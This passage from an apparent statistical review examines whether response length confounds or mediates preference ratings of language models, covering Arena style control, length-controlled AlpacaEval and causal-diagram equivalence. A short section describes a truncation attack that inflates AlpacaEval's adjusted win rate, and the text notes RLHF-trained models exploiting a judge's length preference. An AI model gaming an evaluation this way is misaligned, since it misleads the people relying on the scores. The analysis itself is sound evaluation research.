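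Length is a mediator rather than a confounder in Arena's model ratings, because Arena picks both models before either has written anything and gives them the same prompt. Length is also a mediator in length-controlled AlpacaEval. Scale AI found that the Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, which is why controlling for length penalised them most. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking is not confounded by length, and it already estimates how often people prefer each model's answers as written.

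Length can confound one coefficient in a regression without confounding another. It can confound the coefficient on lists, for example, because a model's habits affect both the length of its responses and its use of lists.

Li and colleagues seem to have been aware of the difficulty, writing that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation." Whether length affects the choice of model is a factual question, but what the ranking should measure was open to interpretation, and their defence of style control is about that. They imagine an accurate but terse model and a less accurate one that writes long, well-formatted answers. If a ranking mixes substance and style, users can't tell from it which model is better on substance. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper on a judge-based test called Arena-Hard, gives the aim as a question: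 "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" The answer would be something like a controlled direct effect, with the differences in style set to zero.

A company that can shorten any model's answers with an instruction may reasonably care more about accuracy than about default length. But the regression gives the right answer only if γ, the style coefficient, measures the effect of style alone. The regression gives each model its own strength, so γ depends largely on whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual for that pairing. If models write more on questions they know more about, γ will include some of the effect of knowledge.

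Li and colleagues acknowledged that length and substantive quality may be correlated in ways their study did not account for. Their example is a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which may make an answer both longer and better. They planned randomised trials for this reason.

The error can be large enough to matter. On Arena's usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. With a length coefficient of 0.249, the adjustment takes roughly 43 points from a model whose answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents'. If half of the coefficient came from the better content of longer answers, about 22 of those points would be removed wrongly.

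In a recent example, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a language model from the same starting point, then asked people to compare the results with one another and with NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own trained version. Without style control, the best agent-trained model, made by GPT-6 Astra, was rated 1,161 and NVIDIA Instruct 1,182. With style control, their ratings were nearly equal, at 1,095 and 1,094.

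With style control, the two models still had similar ratings after a second round of training, at 1,061 and 1,054. But in extra comparisons between them, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of 65 and lost 18. Some of these comparisons used web search and did not count towards the ratings. People preferred NVIDIA Instruct's answers as written, but the regression estimates that they would have had little preference between the two models if the answers had matched in length and formatting.

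The length coefficient also rose between the two rounds, from 0.169, with a 95% interval that included zero, to 0.394. In the first round, lists and bold text both had larger coefficients than length, so length is not always the dominant style factor. A coefficient estimated from one set of models and voters may be wrong for another.

Style control doesn't always stop a model's rating from changing when its answers get longer, as one of the ten models shows. The median answer length of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens in the first round to 508 in the second, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 35 below. The longer answers may have had more substance, or the length term may have fitted very short answers badly.

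If the adjustment isolated substance, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for this on Compar:IA, where the adjustment greatly changes some models' ranks. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, it lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Across 38 other models, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. The samples are too small to show that the adjustment makes agreement worse, but there is no sign that it makes agreement better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

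### Controlling for the cause of the length

When a habit, a prompt or an instruction produces both the attribute and the length, an analyst can control for that cause instead of length. In the earlier example, suppose the wordy habit correlates at 0.8 with length and 0.625 with lists, which produces the 0.5 correlation between length and lists. A regression of the score on lists and the habit gives lists the correct coefficient of 0 and the habit a coefficient of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

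Controlling for the writer's habit instead of length helps when the attribute also makes answers longer. Suppose each extra unit of lists adds 0.2 units of length, regardless of the habit. The total effect of lists on the score is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A regression that controls for the habit gives 0.08, while one that controls for length still gives 0.

Controlling for the cause can also close paths that length leaves open. If the wordy model is also more accurate, and the judge rewards accuracy, there is a second path,

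lists ← model → accuracy → score,

which has nothing to do with length. Adding a separate intercept for each model removes stable differences between models in accuracy, tone and anything else that affects the score.

The method depends on what the cause is:

- **Prompt.** A within-prompt comparison is enough, and pairwise votes already are within-prompt comparisons.
- **Model.** An intercept for each model removes its average habits. In the French votes, a standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning before Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for the model, and 11.0% afterwards. For average sentence length the figure fell from 23.7% to 2.3%.
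- **Instruction.** If some answers came from a request for brevity and others from a request for detail, the analyst can compare answers written under the same request.

A pooled correlation with length can mislead when prompts differ. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a score computed from attention heads, which are components inside a language model, and not a reward score. Across all answers, the score's correlation with length was −0.758, but the type of prompt explained 63.5% of the variation in the score and length only 43.3%. The estimated effects of the prompts did not follow length, since they were positive for prompts that produced answers of about 10 and 384 tokens and negative for those that produced about 165. A separate intercept for each type of prompt could have removed these differences, but a straight-line control for length could not.

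Controlling for the cause is enough when, among answers that share it, nothing else affects both the attribute and the score. This condition is hard to meet. A model may be wordy only on technical questions, in which case controlling for its average wordiness is wrong, and the regression needs a separate term for that model on those questions. Even two answers by the same model to the same prompt can differ by chance, and one may cover more material and use more lists to do so. Coverage then affects both list use and the score, and controlling for the prompt and the model does not account for it.

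Overlap matters here too. If one model always uses lists and another never does, comparing answers within each model reveals nothing about lists.

Controlling for length is a reasonable substitute for controlling for the cause when the cause is unknown, as in a collection of answers whose original instructions are missing. It works well if the unknown cause affects the score only through length and the attribute itself adds little length.

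A researcher who can generate new answers can set the length instruction instead of inferring it. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write shorter, less formatted answers and then tested whether it still gave required investment warnings, such as the risk of losing one's principal. The trained model gave them about 22 percentage points less often than the original. Because training had changed the length of the answers, Han assigned target lengths to both models instead of adjusting for each answer's actual length. The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 points at targets of 400 characters and above, and was indistinguishable from zero at 200 and below. These figures are provisional because Han could not confirm afterwards that the intended model had produced each set of answers. The study also measured whether warnings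 were present, not reward scores, but the same design could show how a judge scores two models asked for answers of the same length.

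## Length as a mediator and the problem of bad controls

Controlling for length can introduce bias when an attribute itself makes answers longer. Caveats, worked examples and tables all add words, so some of the length being held fixed is caused by the attribute.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* quotes a rule of thumb from the economists Angrist and Pischke that good controls are variables already fixed when the cause under study took its value, while bad controls are variables that could be outcomes of that cause. By this rule, a word limit in the prompt is a good control for the effect of caveats because it is set before the answer is written. The length of the finished answer is a bad control because caveats can change it. The rule has exceptions. If caveats add words but length neither affects the score nor shares any other cause with it, controlling for length makes the estimate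 less precise without biasing it, but length seldom meets both conditions.

### Blocking part of the effect

In an earlier example, the judge rewarded length for its own sake. Adding a worked example raised the score by 1.1 points, but its coefficient was only 0.5 once the regression included length. The *Crash Course* calls this overcontrol bias, although the coefficient is biased only as an estimate of the total effect.

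Controlling for length can also block part of the effect when the judge ignores length. Suppose a worked example makes an answer more complete, the judge rewards completeness, and completeness takes words:

worked example → completeness → score

completeness → length.

Length is not on the path from the example to the score, but it is a consequence of completeness, so holding length fixed partly holds completeness fixed. Let all the variables have a standard deviation of one, and let the arrows have strengths of 0.6 (example to completeness), 0.5 (completeness to score) and 0.8 (completeness to length). The total effect of the example is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. With length in the regression, the formula in the *Crash Course* gives

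0.30 × (1 − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.6² × 0.8²) = 0.14.

The coefficient on length is 0.33, although padding an answer wouldn't change this judge's score. An analyst who sees the coefficient on examples fall by half therefore can't conclude that half of the effect was length bias.

### Opening a false path

The control can also create an association where there is no effect at all. This happens when something unmeasured, such as quality, affects both length and the score:

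caveats → length ← quality → score.

Length is a collider here, like the one that detail and repetition produced in the first section. Adjusting for length opens the path from caveats to the score, which is otherwise closed.

Let A be the amount of caveats and Q the quality of the answer. They are independent of each other, and every variable again has a standard deviation of one. Length and the score follow

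L = 0.5A + 0.5Q + noise

R = 0.6Q + noise.

The judge rewards only quality. The correlations are 0.5 between caveats and length, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 between length and the score, and zero between caveats and the score. The coefficient on caveats, after adjusting for length, is

(0 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.2,

and the coefficient on length is

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.4.

| Variables in the regression | Caveats | Length | Quality |
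|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats | 0 | – | – |
| Caveats and length | −0.2 | 0.4 | – |
| Caveats, length and quality | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The middle row is wrong about both variables, and collecting more answers would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. The errors arise because length and caveats together predict quality. If two answers are the same length, the one with more caveats owes less of its length to quality. In this example, one standard deviation more caveats at a fixed length predicts quality a third of a standard deviation lower, and multiplying that by the judge's 0.6 for quality gives −0.2. At a fixed amount of caveats, a longer answer is probably a better one, which produces the 0.4 for length.

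An analyst who took these coefficients at face value would report that the judge penalizes caution and rewards length. The judge has neither bias, but a developer might try to correct both by adding a bonus for caveats and a penalty for length. The resulting model would hedge more and explain less.

Caveats have no effect on the score by any route, so their total and direct effects are both zero, and the −0.2 is not a controlled direct effect either. Leaving length out gives the right answer in this example, and so does measuring quality and including it in the regression.

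In general, the bias in this setup is

−(A→L) × (Q→L) × (Q→R) / [1 − (A→L)²],

where each bracket in the numerator is the strength of an arrow. It depends heavily on how many words the attribute adds. With the other two strengths unchanged, an attribute whose effect on length is 0.1 gets a false coefficient of −0.03, while one whose effect on length is 0.7 gets −0.41. Bold type should therefore suffer much less than tables or long disclaimers. A small real effect can also change sign. If caveats truly raised the score by 0.1, the regression with length would give −0.1.

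The bias changes direction if better answers are shorter, as they might be when weak models produce long, unfocused answers. If the effect of quality on length were −0.5, caveats would appear to raise the score by 0.2, and length would appear to lower it by 0.4.

A false path could have contributed to the lower reward for cautious phrases in the regressions by Eshuijs and colleagues, but probably only a little, because they measured these phrases as a rate.

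The *Crash Course* gives a well-known case from medicine. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking, birth defects and malnutrition all cause low birth weight. A small baby whose mother does not smoke is more likely to have one of the other two problems, which may be more dangerous. Similarly, a short answer without caveats has no space taken up by them, so it is more likely to be short because it lacks substance.

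### The same error in a randomised experiment

As in the therapy trial described earlier, randomly assigning caveats to answers would not make it safe to control for length afterwards. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show this with a survey experiment on about 1,200 people. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A random half also read that Donald Trump had named Eid as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The participants, most of them Democrats, then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep Eid in office.

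The endorsement lowered support by 0.214 points. Because the researchers had assigned it at random, this simple difference is an unbiased estimate of its effect. They then adjusted for how far each participant's own politics were from where that participant placed Eid, which the endorsement could change:

| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.214 |
| Adjusting for perceived political distance | −0.057 (not significant) |
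| Only participants who felt close to Eid | +0.257 |
| Only participants who felt further away | −0.460 |

The endorsement made Eid seem more conservative. Participants who felt close to Eid after reading about the endorsement were therefore more conservative, on average, than those who felt close without reading about it (4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), so adjusting for distance undid the randomisation. Montgomery and colleagues call this error post-treatment bias and stress that it can be of any size and either sign.

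The last two rows of the table also apply to length. An analyst who compares only answers of 200 to 300 words, or keeps only pairs of similar length, is conditioning on length, just like an analyst who adds length to a regression.

Even specialists often make the mistake of conditioning on a variable that the treatment might have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 did this. In nine of the 35, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable.

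Survey researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the variable before the treatment, but asking the question may then change how people respond. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Counting a text's words, however, does not change the text, so someone who adds a caveat to an existing draft can measure the draft's length first and safely control for it.

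### When adjusting may still be the better choice

Most collections of scored answers come without drafts or randomisation. For observational data like these, Rosenbaum (1984) concluded in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* that "no single course of action is appropriate for all such studies". Adjusting and not adjusting can both bias the estimate, for different reasons. He described two situations in which adjusting may be advisable.

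One is when the later variable stands in for an earlier one that nobody recorded. Rosenbaum's example is the use of test scores from the second year of high school in place of scores from before high school. Length can stand in for the breadth of a question in the same way. Suppose broad questions call for long answers, attract worked examples and happen to receive higher scores:

R = 0.3 × examples + 0.2 × breadth

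L = 0.5 × examples + breadth,

where breadth is the number of words the question calls for, and both breadth and length are in hundreds of words. Each example adds 50 words and truly raises the score by 0.3. Suppose also that each additional example goes with 50 more words of breadth. Leaving length out then gives 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is too high. Including it gives 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is too low by the same amount. If an example added only 10 words, including length would give 0.28, and the control would be clearly worth having.

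In the other situation, the groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment should hardly have changed. If answers with bold type are 300 words longer than answers without it, something other than the bold type added those words, and it may also have affected the score.

In both situations, Rosenbaum recommended checking how the conclusion changes under a range of plausible assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later variable. This is easier with text than with many medical or social variables, because an analyst can count the words in the caveats or examples. The count is only a first estimate of the effect on length, since a writer who adds a caveat might cut something else to make room.

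### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known length adjustment for tests that use AI judges deliberately removes a mediator. In AlpacaEval, the evaluated model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not adjust for length, because people had shown similar preferences about length on the data they examined. After the test became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could raise their win rates a great deal by writing longer answers.

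Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They call length one of several "undesirable mediators" between the choice of model and the judge's preference, although their abstract also lists the preference for long outputs among "known confounders". Length is a mediator here, but whether it is undesirable depends on what the win rate should measure.

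Their logistic regression has three terms:

P(model wins) = σ( [θ_m − θ_b] + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + [ψ_m − ψ_b] × γ_x ),

where σ is the same function as in the Arena formula.

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the general advantage of the evaluated model m over the baseline b.
- **Length.** The length difference is the model's length minus the baseline's. The tanh function flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two as 0.96. The coefficient φ is how much length matters.
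- **Instruction.** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects this particular comparison.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated each instruction's difficulty from all the models together, then fitted the other terms separately for each model so that adding a new model to the leaderboard would not change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions.

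Suppose a hypothetical model has a general advantage of −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we leave out the instruction term, its raw win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or about 55%, and its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.4), or about 40%.

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval estimates a controlled direct effect, with length set to that of the baseline's answer. It fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Arena's style control uses one for all models. Each model's coefficient depends on whether that model does better on the instructions where its answer is long relative to the baseline's.

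On the March 2024 leaderboard, the adjustment favoured models with short answers. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were about two thirds as long as the baseline's, rose from 23.6% to 38.1% and gained eight places. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the hypothesis that their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for length.

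Dubois and colleagues tested how easily someone could manipulate the score by asking models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent for four of the six models.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Adjusted: detailed | Adjusted: standard | Adjusted: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
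| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

The adjustment nearly removed the gap between concise and detailed answers for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the other two models, the gap shrank by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Percentage points understate the change at low win rates, but even on the regression's log-odds scale, those gaps fell by only about two fifths.

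The remaining gap could be length bias that the regression did not remove. It could also be a real difference in quality, because a model asked for more detail may provide more useful information, and one asked to be concise may leave some out. Dubois and colleagues count any sensitivity to these prompts against a metric, partly because they want it to reward content over style. But the prompts change content too, so a metric unaffected by them would not reflect any improvement they produced.

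### Two simpler corrections and an attack

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives others had proposed. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less.

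| Metric | Sensitivity to length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from the truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts, relative to the size of the win rate. Length normalisation did surprisingly well for a simple method and resisted the attack better than the regression, but its result no longer behaves like a win rate. The regression's result still does, since a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

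The attack in the last column cuts GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that are much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The resulting system is useless and has a raw win rate of 3.7%, but without any safeguard its length-controlled win rate is 25.9%.

The attack works because it makes quality and length vary together. Every very short answer loses and every answer of normal length wins, so the regression cannot separate the effect of being short from the effect of having no content. If it attributes the losses to length, setting the length difference to zero removes them, and the regression predicts that the model will do well. The length-balanced version is even more vulnerable, probably because the few intact answers make up nearly all of the "longer than the baseline" group, which counts for half of the result.

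Dubois and colleagues responded by adding a small penalty on the size of φ, a technique called regularisation. When either the model term or the length term could explain a loss, the penalty makes the regression favour the model term, so length explains only what is left over. This reduced the attacker's win rate from 25.9% to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

The penalty determines how credit or blame is assigned when the data are not enough to settle it. This is sensible for the attack, because the attacker deliberately ruined the answers. But an ordinary model can produce a milder version of the same pattern if it writes more on subjects it knows well, which is also a problem for Arena's style control. The instruction term accounts only for differences in difficulty that show up in the baseline's results across models, and other differences in difficulty can end up in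 φ.

The penalty does little about this, because Dubois and colleagues chose one weak enough to leave ordinary models' scores practically unchanged. If φ is too large, the adjustment adds too much to the scores of models that write less than the baseline and subtracts too much from the scores of models that write more. Some of the older GPT-4's 14.6-point gain could be due to this overadjustment, though the published results do not show how much.

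### Can Arena votes validate the adjustment?

The main evidence for the adjustment is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those from human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement is not certain (p = 0.07), but 0.98 was the highest correlation that Dubois and colleagues knew of for any automatic test.

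They call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. Arena's own regression showed that those voters also favoured longer answers. If the voters partly share the judge's preference for length, closer agreement with them does not show that the adjustment removed only bias.

Removing length from a judge's scores can raise their correlation with voters' scores even when voters like long answers. In an invented example, suppose models vary in substance and average length, which are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of one. The judge's scores equal substance plus 0.6 × length, and the voters' scores equal substance plus 0.2 × length. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.94, and removing length from the judge's scores raises it to 0.98. These values happen to match the published figures.

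The voters' 0.2 could be a bias, in which case the adjusted scores are better than the votes used to check them. It could also reflect useful information in the longer answers, in which case the adjustment removed credit those answers deserved. The correlation is 0.98 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Removing only two thirds of the judge's length effect would have matched the voters' 0.2 exactly.

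The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is therefore good evidence that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did, but not that the right reward for length is zero. Checking against Arena's style-controlled ranking would not settle what the right reward is, because that ranking makes a similar adjustment.

### An intervention that shortens the responses

In AlpacaEval, length varies because different models write differently. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, altered the internal activity of a single model and found that its responses became shorter. The study concerns patterns of internal activity, called directions, that track whether a text shows empathy. In one experiment, Jisun removed the direction for cognitive empathy (an expressed understanding of what someone is going through) from Google's Gemma-2-9b while it answered 50 prompts. For comparison, Jisun removed five random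 directions, one at a time, on the same prompts.

GPT-4o then rated each response for cognitive empathy and for warmth (affective empathy) on scales from 1 to 7. A separate classifier, trained on human labels, scored cognitive empathy from 0 to 2. Responses averaged 66 words with the empathy direction removed and 100 words with random directions removed. Jisun treats length as downstream of the intervention and reports the estimates with and without it:

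| Regression | GPT-4o: cognitive | GPT-4o: affective | Classifier: cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
| With length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| With length and an intercept for each prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

The first row is the total effect of removing the direction. GPT-4o's cognitive rating rose by 0.0067 points per word, so 34 fewer words account for about 0.23 points, the difference between the first two rows. After the full adjustment, the remaining effect is −0.133 (95% interval −0.35 to 0.08). Jisun concludes that the drop in GPT-4o's cognitive rating was largely due to length and that this judge rewards length.

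The regression supports a weaker conclusion because a response that discusses a person's situation more fully will usually be longer and may deserve a higher rating for understanding. The 0.0067 points per word would then include a reward for that understanding, and adjusting for length would remove part of what the rating is supposed to measure. Jisun partly recognises this, noting that the adjustment cannot rule out other changes that follow the intervention, such as less specific responses.

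The classifier is more informative because it reads at most 64 tokens. Even the shortened responses averaged 66 words, which is usually more than 64 tokens. In most cases, then, the classifier probably processed about the same amount of text with and without the empathy direction. Its score still fell by about 0.2, both before and after the full adjustment. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and this argument does not depend on the regression's causal diagram being right.

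The classifier can detect only large differences in cognitive empathy, because in a test on 617 labelled examples it never chose the middle of its three levels. Jisun points out that the comparison at equal length is partly an extrapolation, because removing the direction almost always shortened the response. A check that averaged the five comparison responses for each prompt gave an adjusted drop of 0.22 in the classifier's score (p = 0.06).

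## Why the same regression fits both readings

Unlike the invented examples so far, real collections of scored answers come without causal diagrams. An analyst cannot tell whether length is a confounder or a mediator from how the other coefficients change when length enters the regression. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) explain why in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*. Analysts measure mediation and confounding the same way, by adding a third variable and seeing how far the coefficient of interest moves. The two are therefore statistically identical, and we can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds.

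### One data set, several causal stories

Suppose that detail and length correlate 0.6 across a large set of answers, that each correlates 0.5 with the score, and that all three variables have a standard deviation of one. The coefficient on detail is 0.5 when detail is the only predictor. With length in the regression it is

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.3125.

The coefficient on length is also 0.3125, because detail and length have the same correlation with the score. The coefficient on detail has fallen by 0.1875, which is 0.6 × 0.3125.

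If detail makes answers longer, length is a mediator. Increasing detail by one standard deviation then raises the score by 0.5, of which 0.1875 comes from the extra length.

Now suppose that each prompt sets a length target, that writers hit it exactly, and that they put more detail into longer answers. Length is then a confounder. More detail at a given target raises the score by only 0.3125, and the other 0.1875 is spurious.

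The same three correlations can come from a judge that ignores length. Suppose detail adds 0.6 to length and 0.5 to the score, while an unmeasured quality unrelated to detail adds 0.5 to length and 0.4 to the score. The correlation between length and the score is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, as before.

| Causal story | Effect of adding detail | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Detail makes answers longer | 0.50 | 0.31 |
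| A length target determines how much detail goes in | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Detail and quality make answers longer, and the judge ignores length | 0.50 | 0 |

The regression gives a coefficient of 0.3125 for both detail and length in all three cases, so a developer cannot determine from these data alone how much a model would gain from adding detail or from padding.

Some of the length may also come from the target and some from the detail, a case between the first two rows. Let a be the length that one more unit of detail adds. If nothing unmeasured affects both length and the score, the total effect of detail is 0.3125 + 0.3125a. This is 0.31 when a is 0, 0.41 when a is 0.3 and 0.5 when a is 0.6. a has to be estimated outside the regression, for example by adding details to existing drafts and counting the added words.

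Suppression, the third effect that MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood discuss, occurs when adding a variable makes a coefficient larger. Suppose detail and length still correlate 0.6, but detail correlates 0.32 with the score and length does not correlate with it. Adding length raises the coefficient on detail from 0.32 to 0.50, and length gets a coefficient of −0.30. If detail makes answers longer, its direct effect on the score is 0.50 and its effect through length is −0.18, for a total of 0.32. If a length target determines the detail, the total effect of detail is 0.50, and the regression without length understates it because length lowers the score. An analyst who included length only if it correlated with the score would leave it out and miss the suppression.

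### What measures of fit can show

The two readings fit equally well because they divide up the same joint distribution in different orders:

P(detail) × P(length | detail) × P(score | detail, length)

= P(length) × P(detail | length) × P(score | detail, length).

Both lines equal the probability of observing a given combination of detail, length and score. The last factor in both is the same regression of the score on detail and length. In the example, it explains 31.25% of the variance in the score and predicts the scores of new answers equally well under either reading. If the relationships are linear and the errors are normally distributed, the two orders also have the same number of parameters, so criteria that penalise complexity cannot distinguish them either.

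Statistical significance doesn't distinguish the two readings. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood propose applying the confidence intervals developed for mediated effects to confounding too. With 1,000 answers, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.23 for the 0.1875 drop in the coefficient on detail. This is good evidence that adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient, but the interval is the same whether the drop is an indirect effect or a bias. As *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* notes, a coefficient that changes in size or sign when a variable is added does not show that the variable is a confounder.

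Rohrer, Hünermund and colleagues explain in *That’s a lot to PROCESS! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* that researchers cannot identify the right mediation model by reversing some of its arrows and choosing whichever version looks better, as some do, or by comparing fit indices. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, make the same point using Markov equivalence classes, which are sets of causal diagrams that imply the same conditional independences. Three variables with an arrow between every pair have six possible diagrams, one for each order of the variables, and all six belong to the same class.

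Rohrer and colleagues add that tests of conditional independence can at least show where a model is wrong. If detail raises the score only by making answers longer, detail and the score should be unrelated among answers of the same length. The coefficient of 0.3125 contradicts this, but it equally contradicts the claim that detail has no effect and length accounts for the whole association. The test can show that a model is missing an arrow between detail and the score, but not which way the arrow between detail and length should point.

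### What preference data leave open

Data on reward scores usually include more than three variables, but measuring more features does not by itself reveal the causal diagram. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues suppose that some diagram connects an answer's features to its true reward, which is what the score is supposed to measure. They argue that preference data identify this diagram only partially at best.

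They call a feature spurious if, given the prompt and the other measured features, the expected true reward does not depend on it. This definition is about associations, and its causal counterpart is that the feature has no direct effect on the true reward. The two definitions agree if the data contain enough variation in each feature, no causal effects cancel out, and nothing unmeasured affects both the features and the true reward. The last condition is hard to meet because few data sets record, for example, how well the writer knew the subject.

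Length is Lamparth and colleagues' main example of a feature with several roles. It is directly linked to true reward through comprehensiveness, but it also carries the effects of hedging, sycophancy and the tendency of some models to write more when they are unsure. These effects can work in opposite directions. In the research they review, reward scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, but the long answers models write under uncertainty tend to be worse. A length coefficient near zero could therefore combine a reward for information with a penalty for rambling.

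Whether length has a direct link to the reward score also depends on which other features the analyst measured. Under the causal definition, an effect is indirect if it passes through another measured feature. Comprehensiveness usually isn't measured, so its contribution looks like a direct effect of length. If an analyst measured it well and added it to the regression, length could be reclassified as spurious even though the answers and the judge hadn't changed.

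Most corrections for length bias start from a regression coefficient or something similar. Lamparth and colleagues stress that this coefficient is not a controlled direct effect. Estimating that effect would require interventions or assumptions that preference data do not justify. They discuss a method from Liu and colleagues (2025) that builds such assumptions into the training data by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts and always marking those responses as worse. The method's guarantee holds only if the assumed diagram and the marking rule are right. Mistaking a coefficient for an effect can make a model worse. In a training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty shortened a model's answers but also made them less accurate on open-ended questions.

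### The order in which things happen

Timing rules out some of the equivalent diagrams. A judge scores an answer after it is written, so the score cannot have changed that answer's length or detail. Only two of the six possible orders remain, detail before length and length before detail, with the score last in both.

Whether length or score comes first is less clear across a model's development. If RLHF has already trained a model to write responses that a reward model scores highly, the length and detail of its responses partly result from earlier scores. Training is then a common cause of both length and detail.

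An answer's word count is final only when the writer stops, so it cannot have caused a detail in the middle. But a target length, a plan or a habit can exist before the first word and influence both what the writer includes and when they stop. People who say that length causes detail usually mean that one of these does.

A length target in the prompt is the easiest of these to check because it is recorded. If the target fully explains why detailed answers are longer, detail and length should be uncorrelated among answers written to the same target. If they are still correlated, something else also links them. Detail may add words, or a writer who knows more about the subject may include more detail and also explain it at greater length. This check cannot show which explanation is right.

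### Comparing within prompts and across writers

The correlation between length and score can depend heavily on which answers we compare. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt with a small Llama model and scored them with five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.316 in absolute value when they pooled the answers to all prompts, but 0.103 among answers to the same prompt. For one reward model, the within-prompt correlation was −0.061.

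Much of the pooled correlation must therefore come from differences between prompts. A correction based on the pooled relationship can strengthen the correlation within prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a curve fitted to score and length across all prompts, the average pooled correlation fell to 0.037, but the average within-prompt correlation rose to 0.116. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.065 to −0.138.

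Even among answers to the same prompt, length can correlate with score without the judge rewarding length. For example, in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all six answer sheets against a rubric. For each judge, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74.

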